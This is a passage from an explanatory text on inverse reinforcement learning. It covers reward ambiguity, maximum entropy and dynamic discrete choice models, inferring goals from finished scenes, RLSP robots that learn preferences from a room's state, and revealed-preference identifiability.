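Taking logarithms gives 2 × step weight − mud weight = 1.39, which is one equation with two unknowns. If the observer assumes each step has a weight of −1, the mud's weight must be about −3.4. But a step weight of 0 and a mud weight of about −1.4 fit the ten trips equally well.

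Gradient ascent does not solve this problem, because the weights it finds depend on where it starts. The walker averaged 3.6 steps and 0.2 patches of mud per trip. With both weights at zero, the model gives the two paths equal probability, for an average of 3 steps and 0.5 patches of mud. The gradient is +0.6 for steps and −0.3 for mud, so the algorithm raises the step weight and lowers the mud weight. It ends with weights of about 0.55 and −0.28, which would mean that the walker enjoys the extra walking.

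The candidate reward functions predict different behaviour in situations that the record does not include. The last column of the table gives the chance, under each one, that the walker would choose a dry path over an equally long one with a patch of mud.

| Step weight | Mud weight | Description of the walker | Takes the dry path |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.39 | dislikes walking, hates mud | 97% |
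| 0 | −1.39 | indifferent to walking, dislikes mud | 80% |
| 0.55 | −0.28 | enjoys walking, slightly dislikes mud | 57% |
| 1 | 0.61 | enjoys walking and mud | 35% |

Watching the walker choose between two such paths would do much to settle the question, which is why Russell's definition includes behaviour in a variety of circumstances. A thousand more trips on the original two paths would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

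### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described a route, including the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The researchers fitted the feature weights to a fifth of the usable trips. Then they gave the model the start and destination of each of the remaining 7,403 trips and had it predict the route.

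On average, the route predicted by the maximum entropy model shared 79 percent of its distance with the one the driver took. The figure was 75 percent for maximum margin and 77 to 78 percent for a model that used the Boltzmann rule at each junction, as Bayesian IRL does. Predicting the fastest route based on road speeds gave 72 percent. The maximum entropy model's lead over the junction-by-junction model was small but statistically significant.

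The learned weights express how much each feature matters to drivers in seconds, such as the delay a driver would accept to avoid a turn. The weights have no natural unit, so to get seconds the researchers had to set interstate driving to the equivalent of 65 miles per hour. They also assumed that drivers want the same things whatever their destination.

IRL has since been applied to road networks on a much larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, which Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million trips. The system improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

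All these results concern prediction. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a reward function can match the paths people take without recovering their preferences. A function that reproduces today's traffic may be wrong about what drivers would do after a new toll or a road closure, and Tran, Bui and Mai found little evidence from actual interventions of this kind. Drivers may avoid a road because it is unpleasant or because they have never heard of it, and a flexible reward function can fit the avoidance in either case.

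### Soft Bellman equations

The path formula suited the streets of Pittsburgh because a driver who turns left reliably ends up on the left-hand road. Ziebart and colleagues needed an approximation for settings where actions have uncertain results, and it assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour. When that assumption fails, the formula gives too much weight to gambles. It weights each action by the average of exp(reward), so a 1 percent chance of a reward of 10 counts as much as a certain reward of 5.4, even though the gamble's average reward is only 0.1.

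Later versions of maximum entropy IRL avoid this by averaging over chance before taking the exponential. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected value of [ log Σ exp(Q(s′, b)) ]

The sum is over the actions b available in the next state. This is the soft Bellman equation, and the agent chooses among the resulting Q-values by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The equation differs from the recursion for a perfect agent only in replacing the maximum over next actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This soft value is never smaller than the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. If one action is far better than the others, the two are almost equal. If two actions are equally good, the soft value is higher by log 2, or 0.69.

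The small bonus in the soft Bellman equation fixes an oddity in the ordinary Boltzmann rule. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good paths from A to B, two of which start along the same road and divide later. At the first fork, the ordinary rule gives each branch half the probability, so the separate path gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. On the way back, the forks come in a different order, so the percentages change. Under the soft Bellman equation, the branch with two paths is worth 0.69 more at the fork, so the agent takes it two thirds of the time and each path has a probability of one third.

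Whether people behave this way depends on the paths. Most people would probably think of two paths as one route if they differ only in which side of a fountain they pass. Tran and colleagues note that transport researchers have developed several corrections for overlapping routes.

### The man who replaced the bus engines

Economists had arrived at equations of the same form two decades earlier by studying a different kind of decision. John Rust's 1987 study concerned Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. An old engine costs more to run and may break down, while a replacement is expensive but resets the mileage to zero. Rust had about ten years of monthly records and wanted to infer how Zurcher weighed these costs.

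As an MDP, the problem has one state variable, the mileage since the last replacement, and two actions. The unknown reward function contains the cost of a replacement and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage. Zurcher might have kept an old engine even if he thought it was expensive to run, because he expected to replace it soon and was putting off the expense, so the model has to include future costs.

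Zurcher sometimes replaced an engine at a mileage at which he kept another, although a perfectly rational agent would normally have one best action in each state. Rust assumed that Zurcher was rational but knew things that were missing from the records, such as an odd noise or a free mechanic. In the model, each option gets a random extra payoff every month, which Zurcher sees but Rust does not. Economists call this approach dynamic discrete choice.

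If these extra payoffs follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the manager's choices obey the soft Bellman equation and the Boltzmann rule. Rust's procedure tries a set of costs, solves the equation for them, and calculates how probable the recorded decisions would be under those costs. It then adjusts the costs and repeats until it can't make the recorded decisions any more probable.

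Kang proves that this model and maximum entropy IRL are equivalent when the scale of their randomness matches. The same reward function then leads to the same behaviour in both, so no amount of recorded behaviour could distinguish them. In Rust's model, Zurcher never makes a mistake and has a reason for every choice that looks random, whereas in the maximum entropy model he chooses partly at random, without any further reason. An observer therefore can't tell from these records alone whether a surprising replacement was an error or had a hidden reason.

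Economists usually want the reward function to predict behaviour under conditions that have never existed. Rust could use his estimates to calculate how often Zurcher would replace engines at a different price. Rawat and Rust give a larger example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show directly what a cut would do, so Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol made most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. The forecast depends on the inferred preferences being right.

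### Classification and regression

Rust's procedure solves a planning problem for every set of costs it tries, which becomes very slow when there are many states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) breaks the task into two standard statistical problems. In the first, a classifier learns to predict the agent's action from the state, which gives an estimate of P(a | s) without requiring a theory of the agent's goals.

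The paper starts with the fact that setting the reward of every action to log P(a | s) explains the behaviour perfectly. For the walker, this means giving path 2 a reward of log 0.8, or −0.22, and path 1 a reward of log 0.2, or −1.61. These rewards reproduce the 8 trips out of 10 but give no information about mud. The true reward function may be one of many that produce the same policy, so the observer has to add an assumption that doesn't come from the recorded behaviour.

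A common choice is an anchor, an action whose reward the observer claims to know in every state. For example, an economist might set the reward of doing nothing to zero. The value of each state then follows from an equation without any maximum or search:

V(s) = R(s, anchor) − log P(anchor | s) + γ × expected V(s′) after the anchor

An agent that rarely chooses the anchor must have something better to do, and the logarithm measures how much better. The observer can solve this equation by regression, fitting V to the recorded states. The reward of any other action is then what remains after subtracting the value of the future:

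R(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ × expected V(s′) after a

The paper generalises this to other assumptions, such as a known average reward in each state. In medicine, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply that average. These alternatives help when the agent rarely takes any suitable anchor action. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier neural network method that depended on an anchor.

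The recovered reward function is only as accurate as the anchor, the reward fixed by assumption. If an economist set the reward of keeping an engine to zero at every mileage, the calculation would represent the rising cost of running old engines as a rising reward to Zurcher for replacing them. The resulting reward function would predict his decisions just as well as before.

This does not always matter. The paper proves that even the empty reward log P(a | s) correctly ranks any two policies by the agent's true reward, as long as the world and the discount rate stay the same and the model of choice is right. The anchor matters when the world changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward function as a description of what the agent cares about.

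### Learning from people who do it badly

The methods so far rely on the assumption that demonstrators do the best thing most often. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider a record in which no demonstrator does. Methods that maximise the probability of the record tend to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did frequently, even if it was a mistake.

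An alternative method requires a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. For each demonstrator, the algorithm finds every reward function under which the shortfall stays within that limit. It then keeps only the reward functions found for every demonstrator.

Suppose exactly one of three orchards has fruit. Nine pickers make 60 percent of their visits to orchard B and 40 percent to A. The tenth picker makes 60 percent to C and 40 percent to A. Their foreman has seen the baskets and reports that each picker brought back at least 40 percent of what a perfect picker would have. If the fruit were in B, the tenth picker would have picked nothing, and if it were in C, the other nine would have picked nothing. The fruit must therefore be in A, although every picker went somewhere else more often. An observer who only counted visits would choose B,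 because it received the most.

Kim and colleagues prove that each additional demonstrator can only narrow the set of possible reward functions or leave it unchanged. If the demonstrators' failings are varied enough, the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would have produced, even though none of them is near optimal. They also construct cases in which a maximum entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the bound on their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. Experiments in a grid world and in training a language model agreed with the theory.

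A reward function that assigns everything the same value always passes, since nobody can fall short under it, so the algorithm needs an extra rule to exclude it. If the foreman sets the limits too strictly, the true reward function is excluded from the set, and if he sets them too leniently, the set hardly narrows. The foreman could judge the pickers because he already knew that baskets of fruit were what counted. Someone trying to discover a maker's goals from scratch usually has nobody with that knowledge to consult.

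## What can be inferred from a finished scene when nobody saw the actions?

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a record of what the agent did, but often the observer has only the scene the agent left behind. People fill in some of the missing history without trying. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe an experiment in which a whole biscuit changed abruptly into one with a bite missing, and viewers had the illusion that the change was gradual. The illusion covers only the latest event. People don't see flour and butter being mixed and baked when they look at a biscuit, so they have to work out earlier events by reasoning.

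### Crumbs on the floor

Lopez-Brau and colleagues studied this reasoning with plans of small rooms. Each room is a grid of 7 by 7 squares, with possible goals in three of the corners, up to three doors and sometimes a few walls. Someone has walked through and dropped one pile of crumbs. From this scene s, the observer has to infer the door d and the goal g:

P(d, g | s) ∝ P(d, g) × Σ P(s | t) × P(t | d, g)

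As before, the sum runs over every path t the walker might have taken. P(t | d, g) comes from the Boltzmann rule, with so little randomness that almost all the probability goes to the shortest paths. The walker is equally likely to drop the crumbs on any square of the path, so P(s | t) is 1 divided by the number of squares on the path if the path includes the square with the crumbs, and 0 if it does not.

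Suppose someone left crumbs in a room with one door and two possible goals, A and B, which were equally likely beforehand. A has one shortest path, which is 4 squares long and passes the crumbs. B has two shortest paths, each 8 squares long, and only one of them passes the crumbs.

| Path | Chance of taking it, given the goal | Chance of crumbs in that square | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
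| To B, past the crumbs | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.0625 |
| To B, the other way | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of A is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8. The path to A also has a probability of 0.8, and the path that passes the crumbs on its way to B has a probability of 0.2. An observer who knew the path would also know the door and the goal, because they are its two ends.

A is four times as likely as B for two reasons. Someone heading for B would have passed the spot with the crumbs only half the time, and their path would have twice as many squares, so the crumbs would be half as likely to land on any particular one. The effect of path length depends on the assumption that every walker drops exactly one pile. If people instead dropped crumbs at a low, steady rate, a longer walk would also produce more piles, and the probability of A would fall to about two thirds.

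### Testing event reconstruction

Lopez-Brau and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 40 online participants in the United States. In the first, participants looked at 23 rooms and used sliders to rate how likely each goal and door was. They were told that all doors and goals were equally likely and that the walker went straight to a single goal. The average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at r = 0.94, and the fit was almost as good for doors as for goals. Participants also tended to be unsure about the same rooms for which the model's predictions were uncertain. In one room, for example, the crumbs left little doubt about the goal but could have come from someone entering by either of two doors.

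People might have used a shortcut, such as choosing the goal nearest the crumbs. The researchers had designed the rooms so that simple shortcuts would often fail, and they also built a comparison model that used only surface cues: the distances from the crumbs to the goals and doors, the number of doors, and combinations of these. They fitted this model to participants' answers for 22 of the rooms before using it to predict the remaining one, whereas they had fixed the settings of the reconstruction model before collecting any answers. The comparison model's correlation with people's judgements was still only 0.49. However, it was fitted only to which goal people favoured in each room, not how strongly they favoured it, which put it at a disadvantage.

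In the second experiment, new participants saw the same rooms and drew the path they thought the walker had taken. Every path had to start at a door, pass the crumbs and end at a goal. The reconstruction model gave these drawings a probability thousands of times higher than a model of aimless wandering did, though aimless wandering is a weak baseline. More informatively, the share of drawings that began at each door or ended at each goal correlated at 0.89 with the ratings from participants in the first experiment.

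Each person could draw only one path per room, so if everyone had drawn the most likely path, the drawings would have been nearly identical. Instead, the variety in the drawings matched the uncertainty in the ratings. Lopez-Brau and colleagues take this to suggest that people imagine possible paths in proportion to their probability. The drawings could also have varied because people held firm but different opinions.

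The third experiment used 15 rooms with two piles of crumbs, and participants judged whether one person or two had been there. The model compares single paths that pass both piles with pairs of paths that each pass one. Its correlation with people's judgements was lower, at 0.76, and the estimate is imprecise because the experiment used so few rooms. A rival model based on surface cues had a correlation of only 0.19. People's judgements differed most from the model's in rooms where one answer was only somewhat more likely than the other. The researchers suggest that judging such rooms requires precisely comparing two large sets of possible paths.

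The experiments are good evidence that people reason by reconstructing paths, but no real person had walked through any of these rooms, so the results can't show how often people would be right about an actual walker. The set-up also made the task easier, since the participants knew that someone had been there, where the person might have been going, and that the person had not wandered about.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues suspect that inferring unseen actions from a scene takes more than an understanding of minds and of objects, and that connecting the two may be a separate skill. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators and an intricate social life. But they do not react to a python's tracks as a sign that a python is nearby, or to a gazelle carcass in a tree as a sign of a leopard. This seems to be true even of monkeys that have watched a predator leave such signs.

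### Noticing that somebody was there

Outside the laboratory, an observer first has to notice that someone made a scene. In *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning* (2021), Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues give the example of a stack of rocks in the woods. Their model uses a physics engine, a program that simulates how objects fall and collide, to estimate how likely a scene is to arise naturally. The less likely that is, the stronger the case for an agent. The results suggest that people are sensitive to how a scene physically came about as well as to how it looks.

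A low probability is not enough to indicate an agent. Any exact arrangement of fallen leaves is extremely improbable, yet nobody wonders who arranged them. A stack of rocks is different because people do sometimes stack rocks, so an agent makes the scene far likelier than wind and gravity do. In terms of Bayes' rule, the observer needs the ratio of the two likelihoods:

P(agent | s) / P(no agent | s) = [ P(s | agent) / P(s | no agent) ] × [ P(agent) / P(no agent) ]

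Order is a good sign of an agent when an agent is much more likely than a natural force to produce it. *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information* cites earlier research in which infants who saw a nonrandom sample of objects expected that a person, not a mechanical claw, had drawn it. Order is weaker evidence of an agent when a natural force can also produce it, so an evenly timed scale in the xylophone experiment could point to a rolling ball.

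People sometimes infer an agent where there is none. Some psychologists think people are innately too ready to detect agents, and so credit an agent with whatever they cannot explain. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner connect this with belief in supernatural agents and with the argument that the order of nature proves there is a creator. In terms of the ratio, someone who knows no natural process that could produce a pattern will set P(s | no agent) too low.

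Small errors that suggest a person made an object also help narrow down how it was made. People tend to judge that overly perfect objects came from a factory. But people also run factories, so the flaws in a handmade bowl are mainly evidence about the process and give little evidence about what the bowl was for.

### Open drawers and missing crumbs

Scenes can also be evidence of what someone knew. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe work by Pelz and colleagues (2020) in which young children looked at pictures of a chest with some drawers open and others closed. A single open drawer suggests that the person knew where to look, while a row of open drawers suggests a search. The children could infer whether the person had been looking for something or just playing, and how sure the person had been of where it was. A Bayesian model predicted their answers well.

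Preschoolers can also judge from finished block towers which one was harder to build. Effort is relevant to goals because someone who put more effort into a tower probably cared more about having it. The child can't see that effort in the finished tower, so they have to infer it from what building the tower would have involved.

A clean scene can also be evidence. In *What happened here?*, Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found that children consider how hard a trace would be to conceal when they interpret its absence. Lifting an upside-down cup full of rice will probably leave grains on the table, but someone can lift a cup covering a few large stones and put it back without leaving any sign.

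Suppose an observer thinks it 50 percent likely that someone has lifted a cup, and sees no trace on the table. If the cup holds rice, and lifting it leaves grains nine times out of ten, the probability that someone lifted it falls to 9 percent. If it holds stones, and lifting it leaves a trace only one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47 percent. The table looks the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the observer knows about rice and stones.

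People can make some judgements about an absent person without reconstructing what happened. Someone who sees a messy room may decide at once that its owner is disorganised. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner use this example to argue that people also connect physical scenes directly with traits. Such shortcuts are quick, but they ignore how the scene came about. The room may be messy only because the owner had to pack in a hurry that morning.

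### Copied designs

When two people make the same thing, one may have copied the other, or both may have found the design independently. In experiments that Jara-Ettinger and Schachner review, children and adults considered both how similar the objects were and whether the makers' goals and constraints could have led them to the same design separately. They therefore treated identical designs as stronger evidence of copying when the design was inefficient.

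Suppose two children each build a toy railway between the same two points, and an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the second child copied the first. A copier always reproduces the first track. Among children who work alone, 60 percent lay a straight track and 2 percent add one particular loop. If both tracks are straight, the probability of copying rises only to about 63 percent. If both have the loop, it rises to 98 percent. But if a large box on the floor makes the loop the shortest route, most children would build the loop without copying, so the match is again weak evidence.

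Copying also makes a design less useful as evidence of its maker's goals. The second child may have had no use for the loop and kept it only because the first track had one. An observer who assumes that every feature serves a purpose would invent a reason for the loop. Copying can also show who has been in contact with whom, since people who share an odd design have probably met or learned from a common source.

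### A person caught halfway

A single image can also show an agent that is still on its way. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models how an observer infers from such a snapshot where the agent came from and where it is going. The calculation is almost the same as for the crumbs. The snapshot could show the agent at any point on its path, so each path through the observed position is weighted in inverse proportion to its length.

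The newer method's main advance is in computation. It starts at the observed position and works forwards to the goal and backwards towards possible starting points, so every path passes through that position. Lopez-Brau and colleagues had simulated whole walks from door to goal and discarded every walk that missed the crumbs. This took more than 300,000 simulated walks per goal, even in a room with fewer than 49 free squares.

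Chandra and colleagues borrowed the idea of working backwards from computer graphics. A program that renders a scene can trace light rays backwards from the camera, because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera. Their method likewise steps back from the agent's position to earlier positions, favouring those from which a sensible agent would have come. It uses a weighted coin flip to decide when to stop. It then corrects for both the favouring and the random stopping, so that its estimate of the likelihood is right on average.

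Chandra and colleagues report that the new method needed only ten samples per goal for results of similar quality, about 30,000 times fewer than Lopez-Brau and colleagues had used. The earlier work may have used more samples than it needed. In a simple room with two doors, ten samples of the old method already came close to the right probabilities. The new method's advantage was much clearer in harder problems. In a task with lettered blocks, its average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.36, which is still considerable, compared with 0.99 for the old method, which often failed to produce a single usable sample.

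In the block task, someone was stacking blocks to spell a word when a fire alarm forced them to leave. From a snapshot of the unfinished stacks, participants inferred the intended word and which blocks the person had touched. In another task, an agent stood next to a green key, and people inferred that it wanted the blue gem behind the green door. The model's answers correlated strongly with people's in all three kinds of task, with 200 participants in each experiment.

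Chandra and colleagues also applied the method to the student and the food trucks. A snapshot shows him beside the building and heading towards the Korean truck, with a Lebanese truck parked on the far side. The model infers that he has already looked round the corner and that he likes Mexican food best. This matches the answer people gave when they watched the whole walk, but the researchers did not test people on the snapshot. The method still needs a list of possible goals, because it considers each one in turn.

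### What an unbroken vase can show

A robot that starts work in someone's home, like a visitor at an empty reception desk, sees a finished scene but not the actions that produced it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually arranged the place to suit themselves before the robot arrives. That arrangement could help the robot infer what people leave out of their instructions. A person who sends a robot to the door will rarely remember to list everything it should not break on the way.

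Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), tries to infer these unstated preferences from the room. It assumes that a resident, Alice, has been acting there for T steps and is Boltzmann-rational. As in maximum entropy IRL, her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. If θ stands for the weights and s₀ for the room as the robot finds it, then

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

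where the sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀. To find the weights that make s₀ most probable, the algorithm considers each possible past and works out how maximum entropy IRL would adjust the weights if that past were on record. It averages these adjustments, giving more weight to the pasts that are more probable in the light of s₀ and the current weights. Then it changes the weights accordingly and repeats the process.

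Suppose Alice has two equally short routes to a door, and one of them goes straight through a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a 50 percent chance of surviving her first trip. If she does care, it is certain to survive. A robot that began with even odds and finds the vase intact after one trip should therefore think it 67 percent likely that she cares, rising to 99.9 percent after ten trips. But if neither route passes the vase, it survives whether or not she cares, so the robot can't learn her preference from finding it intact.

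Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds, where they gave the robot an instruction that left out part of what Alice wanted. The robot acted on a weighted sum of the instruction and the inferred reward. The researchers compared it with a robot that only followed the instruction and with two that also avoided side effects in general. One tried to keep every feature of the room as it was. The other tried to avoid making any situation impossible to reach later, using a measure called relative reachability. The table shows which robots did what Alice wanted when the algorithm was given her starting point.

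| World | Instruction only | Keep everything the same | Keep options open | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples | no | no | no | yes |
| Batteries, incomplete instruction | no | no | no | yes |
| Distant vase | no | yes | yes | no |

In the vase room, Alice has reached her door without breaking the vase, so RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight and the robot walks around the vase. RLSP also gives carpets a small positive weight, because Alice's likely paths happened to cross them. The data don't show whether she likes carpets or the door beyond them. In the next world, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if anyone steps on it. The robot that tries to keep everything the same breaks the train at once to stop it from moving.

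The apple world has three trees and a basket, and the robot's instructions give it no task. The basket was empty when Alice started and now contains two apples. RLSP infers that she values apples in the basket, so the robot begins to pick them. A robot that only avoids side effects would not pick apples, because the evidence for the task is a change that Alice made.

In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. The scene started with two spare batteries and now has one, and the train is still running. The robot's instruction mentions only a door. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, so the robot delivers the remaining battery and otherwise waits at the door. RLSP also infers that she dislikes spare batteries, because the same action uses up a battery and keeps the train going. The mistake is harmless here, but a robot with the same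 weights might throw batteries away in a house without a train.

RLSP fails to protect the distant vase, which stands on the robot's route but nowhere near Alice's. Because Alice would not have passed the vase, its survival is no evidence that she cares about it. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walks straight through the vase. That weight is correct given the evidence RLSP has. The two cautious robots do better because they avoid breaking things whether or not anyone has shown a preference.

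When Shah and colleagues had the algorithm treat every starting state as equally likely, instead of telling it where Alice had started, the robot avoided the distant vase. Some possible starting points would have taken Alice past the vase, so the fact that it was unbroken now counted as evidence that she had been careful. The spurious liking for carpets in the first room also disappeared, because the algorithm considered more routes. However, if Alice did start in the far corner, the algorithm inferred her care from routes she did not take.

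### What RLSP has to know in advance

RLSP needs the transition function to distinguish the effects of Alice's actions from what would have happened anyway. Without a model in which apples stay on the tree until someone picks them, a robot could not treat a full basket as evidence of work. Shah and colleagues also wrote the features by hand. They call both assumptions unrealistic and present the worlds as a proof of concept. Since they designed each world to show a particular strength or weakness, the table does not indicate how often RLSP would succeed in real homes.

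The algorithm also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost anything could explain what she did, and the inferred weights are vague. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But it underestimates how much she wanted what she was trying to achieve, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she doesn't want apples very much.

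Some preferences leave no evidence of this kind. People want the air to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they care about it. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), by Lindner, Shah and colleagues, adds the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that assumes the room is as Bob wants it will leave the mess alone. To avoid this, it would have to know what else Bob had to do. Most rooms also show the work of several people, and the result may be a compromise that none of them wanted.

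### Learning a skill from one state

RLSP evaluates every possible past, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Lindner and colleagues developed Deep RLSP to extend it to simulated robots with continuous movement. They trained neural networks to simulate backwards from the present state. One network predicts the action that probably came just before, and another predicts the state in which the agent took that action. Repeating these two steps produces a plausible past.

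The algorithm then starts from the beginning of that past and simulates forwards, using a policy that fits its current guess about the reward. The adjustment to the weights is

change in weights ∝ features in the reconstructed past − features in the forward simulation

Suppose the current guess is that the agent likes breaking vases. The reconstructed past ends with an intact vase, because the observer found one, but in the forward simulation the agent breaks it. The algorithm therefore lowers the reward for broken vases. It stops changing the reward weights when the two simulations agree.

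In one test, the algorithm received a single state of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg. It learned to balance in much the same way, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. Given one state from the middle of a jump, the algorithm learned only erratic hops, but with 50 states it matched the jump fairly closely. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a single mid-air state doesn't show what the rest of the jump looked like. They judged both skills mainly by watching videos, because neither skill had a reward function.

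A single state contained more information than a photograph would, because it included the speed of every joint. The balancing cheetah's low joint speeds, for example, show that it is not halfway through a somersault.

For other tasks, the researchers knew the true reward and could score the results. They also tried a much simpler method, which rewards the robot for reaching states that resemble the observed one and does not reconstruct what happened before it. The table gives each method's average scores when it received one state. The expert is the policy that produced the state.

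| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Resemblance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |

The method that used resemblance alone did better than Deep RLSP at running in both directions, probably because a body in mid-run already looks like it is running. It failed completely on the pendulum and did not reproduce the balancing or jumping skills at all. Deep RLSP's pendulum score averages three runs that differed enormously, so it is weak evidence of success. An existing imitation method that was also given the expert's action balanced the pendulum perfectly from a single step.

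Deep RLSP no longer needs handwritten features or a correct value for T, but it needs a simulator and a large stock of movements from which to learn features and how to run the physics in reverse. For the pendulum, this stock had to include examples from an expert, because random movements never keep a pendulum upright for long. The reverse networks were hard to train, and their errors accumulated, so the algorithm looked back at most ten steps. Lindner and colleagues attribute the cheetah's falls to this limit. All the states also came from agents that were already good at their tasks, and an observer looking at a stranger's room can't assume the same about the stranger.

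### The state of the world as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats the state of a room as something its occupants chose. Whoever lined up the shoes by the door could have left them in a heap. On this view, a state is evidence of the same general kind as a demonstration, a correction or a decision to switch a robot off. Each is a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as one.

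To apply the Boltzmann rule to a state, Jeon and colleagues need to give it a reward. They use the average reward of all the pasts that end in it:

P(s | R) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the pasts that end in s)

RLSP adds up the probabilities of the possible pasts instead of averaging their rewards first, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose the shoes could have ended up in a row through either a quick tidy with a reward of 0 or a clumsy one with a reward of −4. With β = 1, adding the exponentials gives e⁰ + e⁻⁴, or about 1.02, so the clumsy past hardly matters. Averaging the rewards first gives e⁻², or about 0.14, because both pasts count equally. The neat row then looks like a worse choice merely because there is also a bad way to produce it. RLSP is closer to event reconstruction in that it accounts for how likely the person was to take each route.

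Treating a state as a choice lets a robot combine it with other evidence by multiplying the likelihoods, as with the walker's turns at successive forks. The robot can start with what it infers from the room and update when she corrects it or demonstrates a task. It could also ask her about a preference it can't infer from the room, such as whether she cares about the distant vase.

The robot still has to work out what Alice's options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may get them wrong when nobody has stated them. If Alice cannot reach the top shelf, she did not choose to leave it dusty. A robot that wrongly assumes she could have cleaned it will conclude that she prefers it dusty.

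## What does behaviour leave open even when the agent is rational?

Suppose an observer, unlike the robot in Alice's house, knows exactly what options the agent has. The observer also knows how the agent's actions affect the world and how the agent chooses, including the value of β, and can watch for as long as they like. Even this observer cannot recover the whole reward function from the agent's behaviour in one setting.

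### Revealed preference

Economists faced a simpler version of this problem when studying shoppers. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer choice on what people buy, because nobody can observe how much satisfaction they get from it. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Samuelson assumed she is consistent, meaning that she never reveals the opposite preference at other prices.

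Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. In the first week a shopper buys one apple and four loaves for £9, although four apples and one loaf would have cost only £6. In the second week she buys four apples and one loaf for £9, although her first basket would now have cost only £6. Her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other, which makes no sense if her tastes are stable and she would rather have more than less.

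Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, for any finite list of prices and purchases, some utility function explains the whole list if and only if the revealed preferences never form such a circle. A utility function here gives every basket of goods a score that rises with the amount of each good. If one such function explains the list, then one with diminishing returns also does. No finite record of shopping could therefore show that a person's real preferences lack diminishing returns.

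Even consistent choices may not reveal what someone prefers. If a shopper has only £6 to spend each week and buys a £6 basket two weeks in a row, her choices are consistent, but they don't show whether she prefers it to a £9 basket she couldn't afford. Even a record of her choices at every possible price can at best give the order of her preferences, not their strength. If each basket had a score for how much she likes it, cubing every score would change the gaps between them but leave the order, and so her choices, the same.

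Sequences of choices add another difficulty, because an agent may take an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) say the fundamental challenge of IRL is to separate immediate rewards from future ones. They trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could work out a controller's objective from its optimal behaviour.

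### What mistakes reveal

Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour fits a reward of zero everywhere, because every action is then equally good. An observer can rule out that answer by assuming that the agent sometimes takes each of its equally good actions, since an indifferent agent would then sometimes take every available action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which rewards still fit the behaviour. The observer can assign any value to each state and make every inferior action as bad as they like. For example, someone who never touches a hot stove may find the idea slightly unpleasant or unbearable.

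A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals more, because the rate of its mistakes depends on how much value they lose. An observer who knows β can work out the differences in Q from how often the agent chooses each action. An agent with a reward of zero everywhere would choose every action equally often, so an observer who sees otherwise can rule out that reward. Skalse and colleagues find that when people compare two examples of behaviour, noisy comparisons can likewise be more informative than perfect ones. This depends on knowing the exact form of the noise. Without β, for example, the observer could not determine the scale of the rewards. The rest of this section takes β to be 1.

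### Potential shaping

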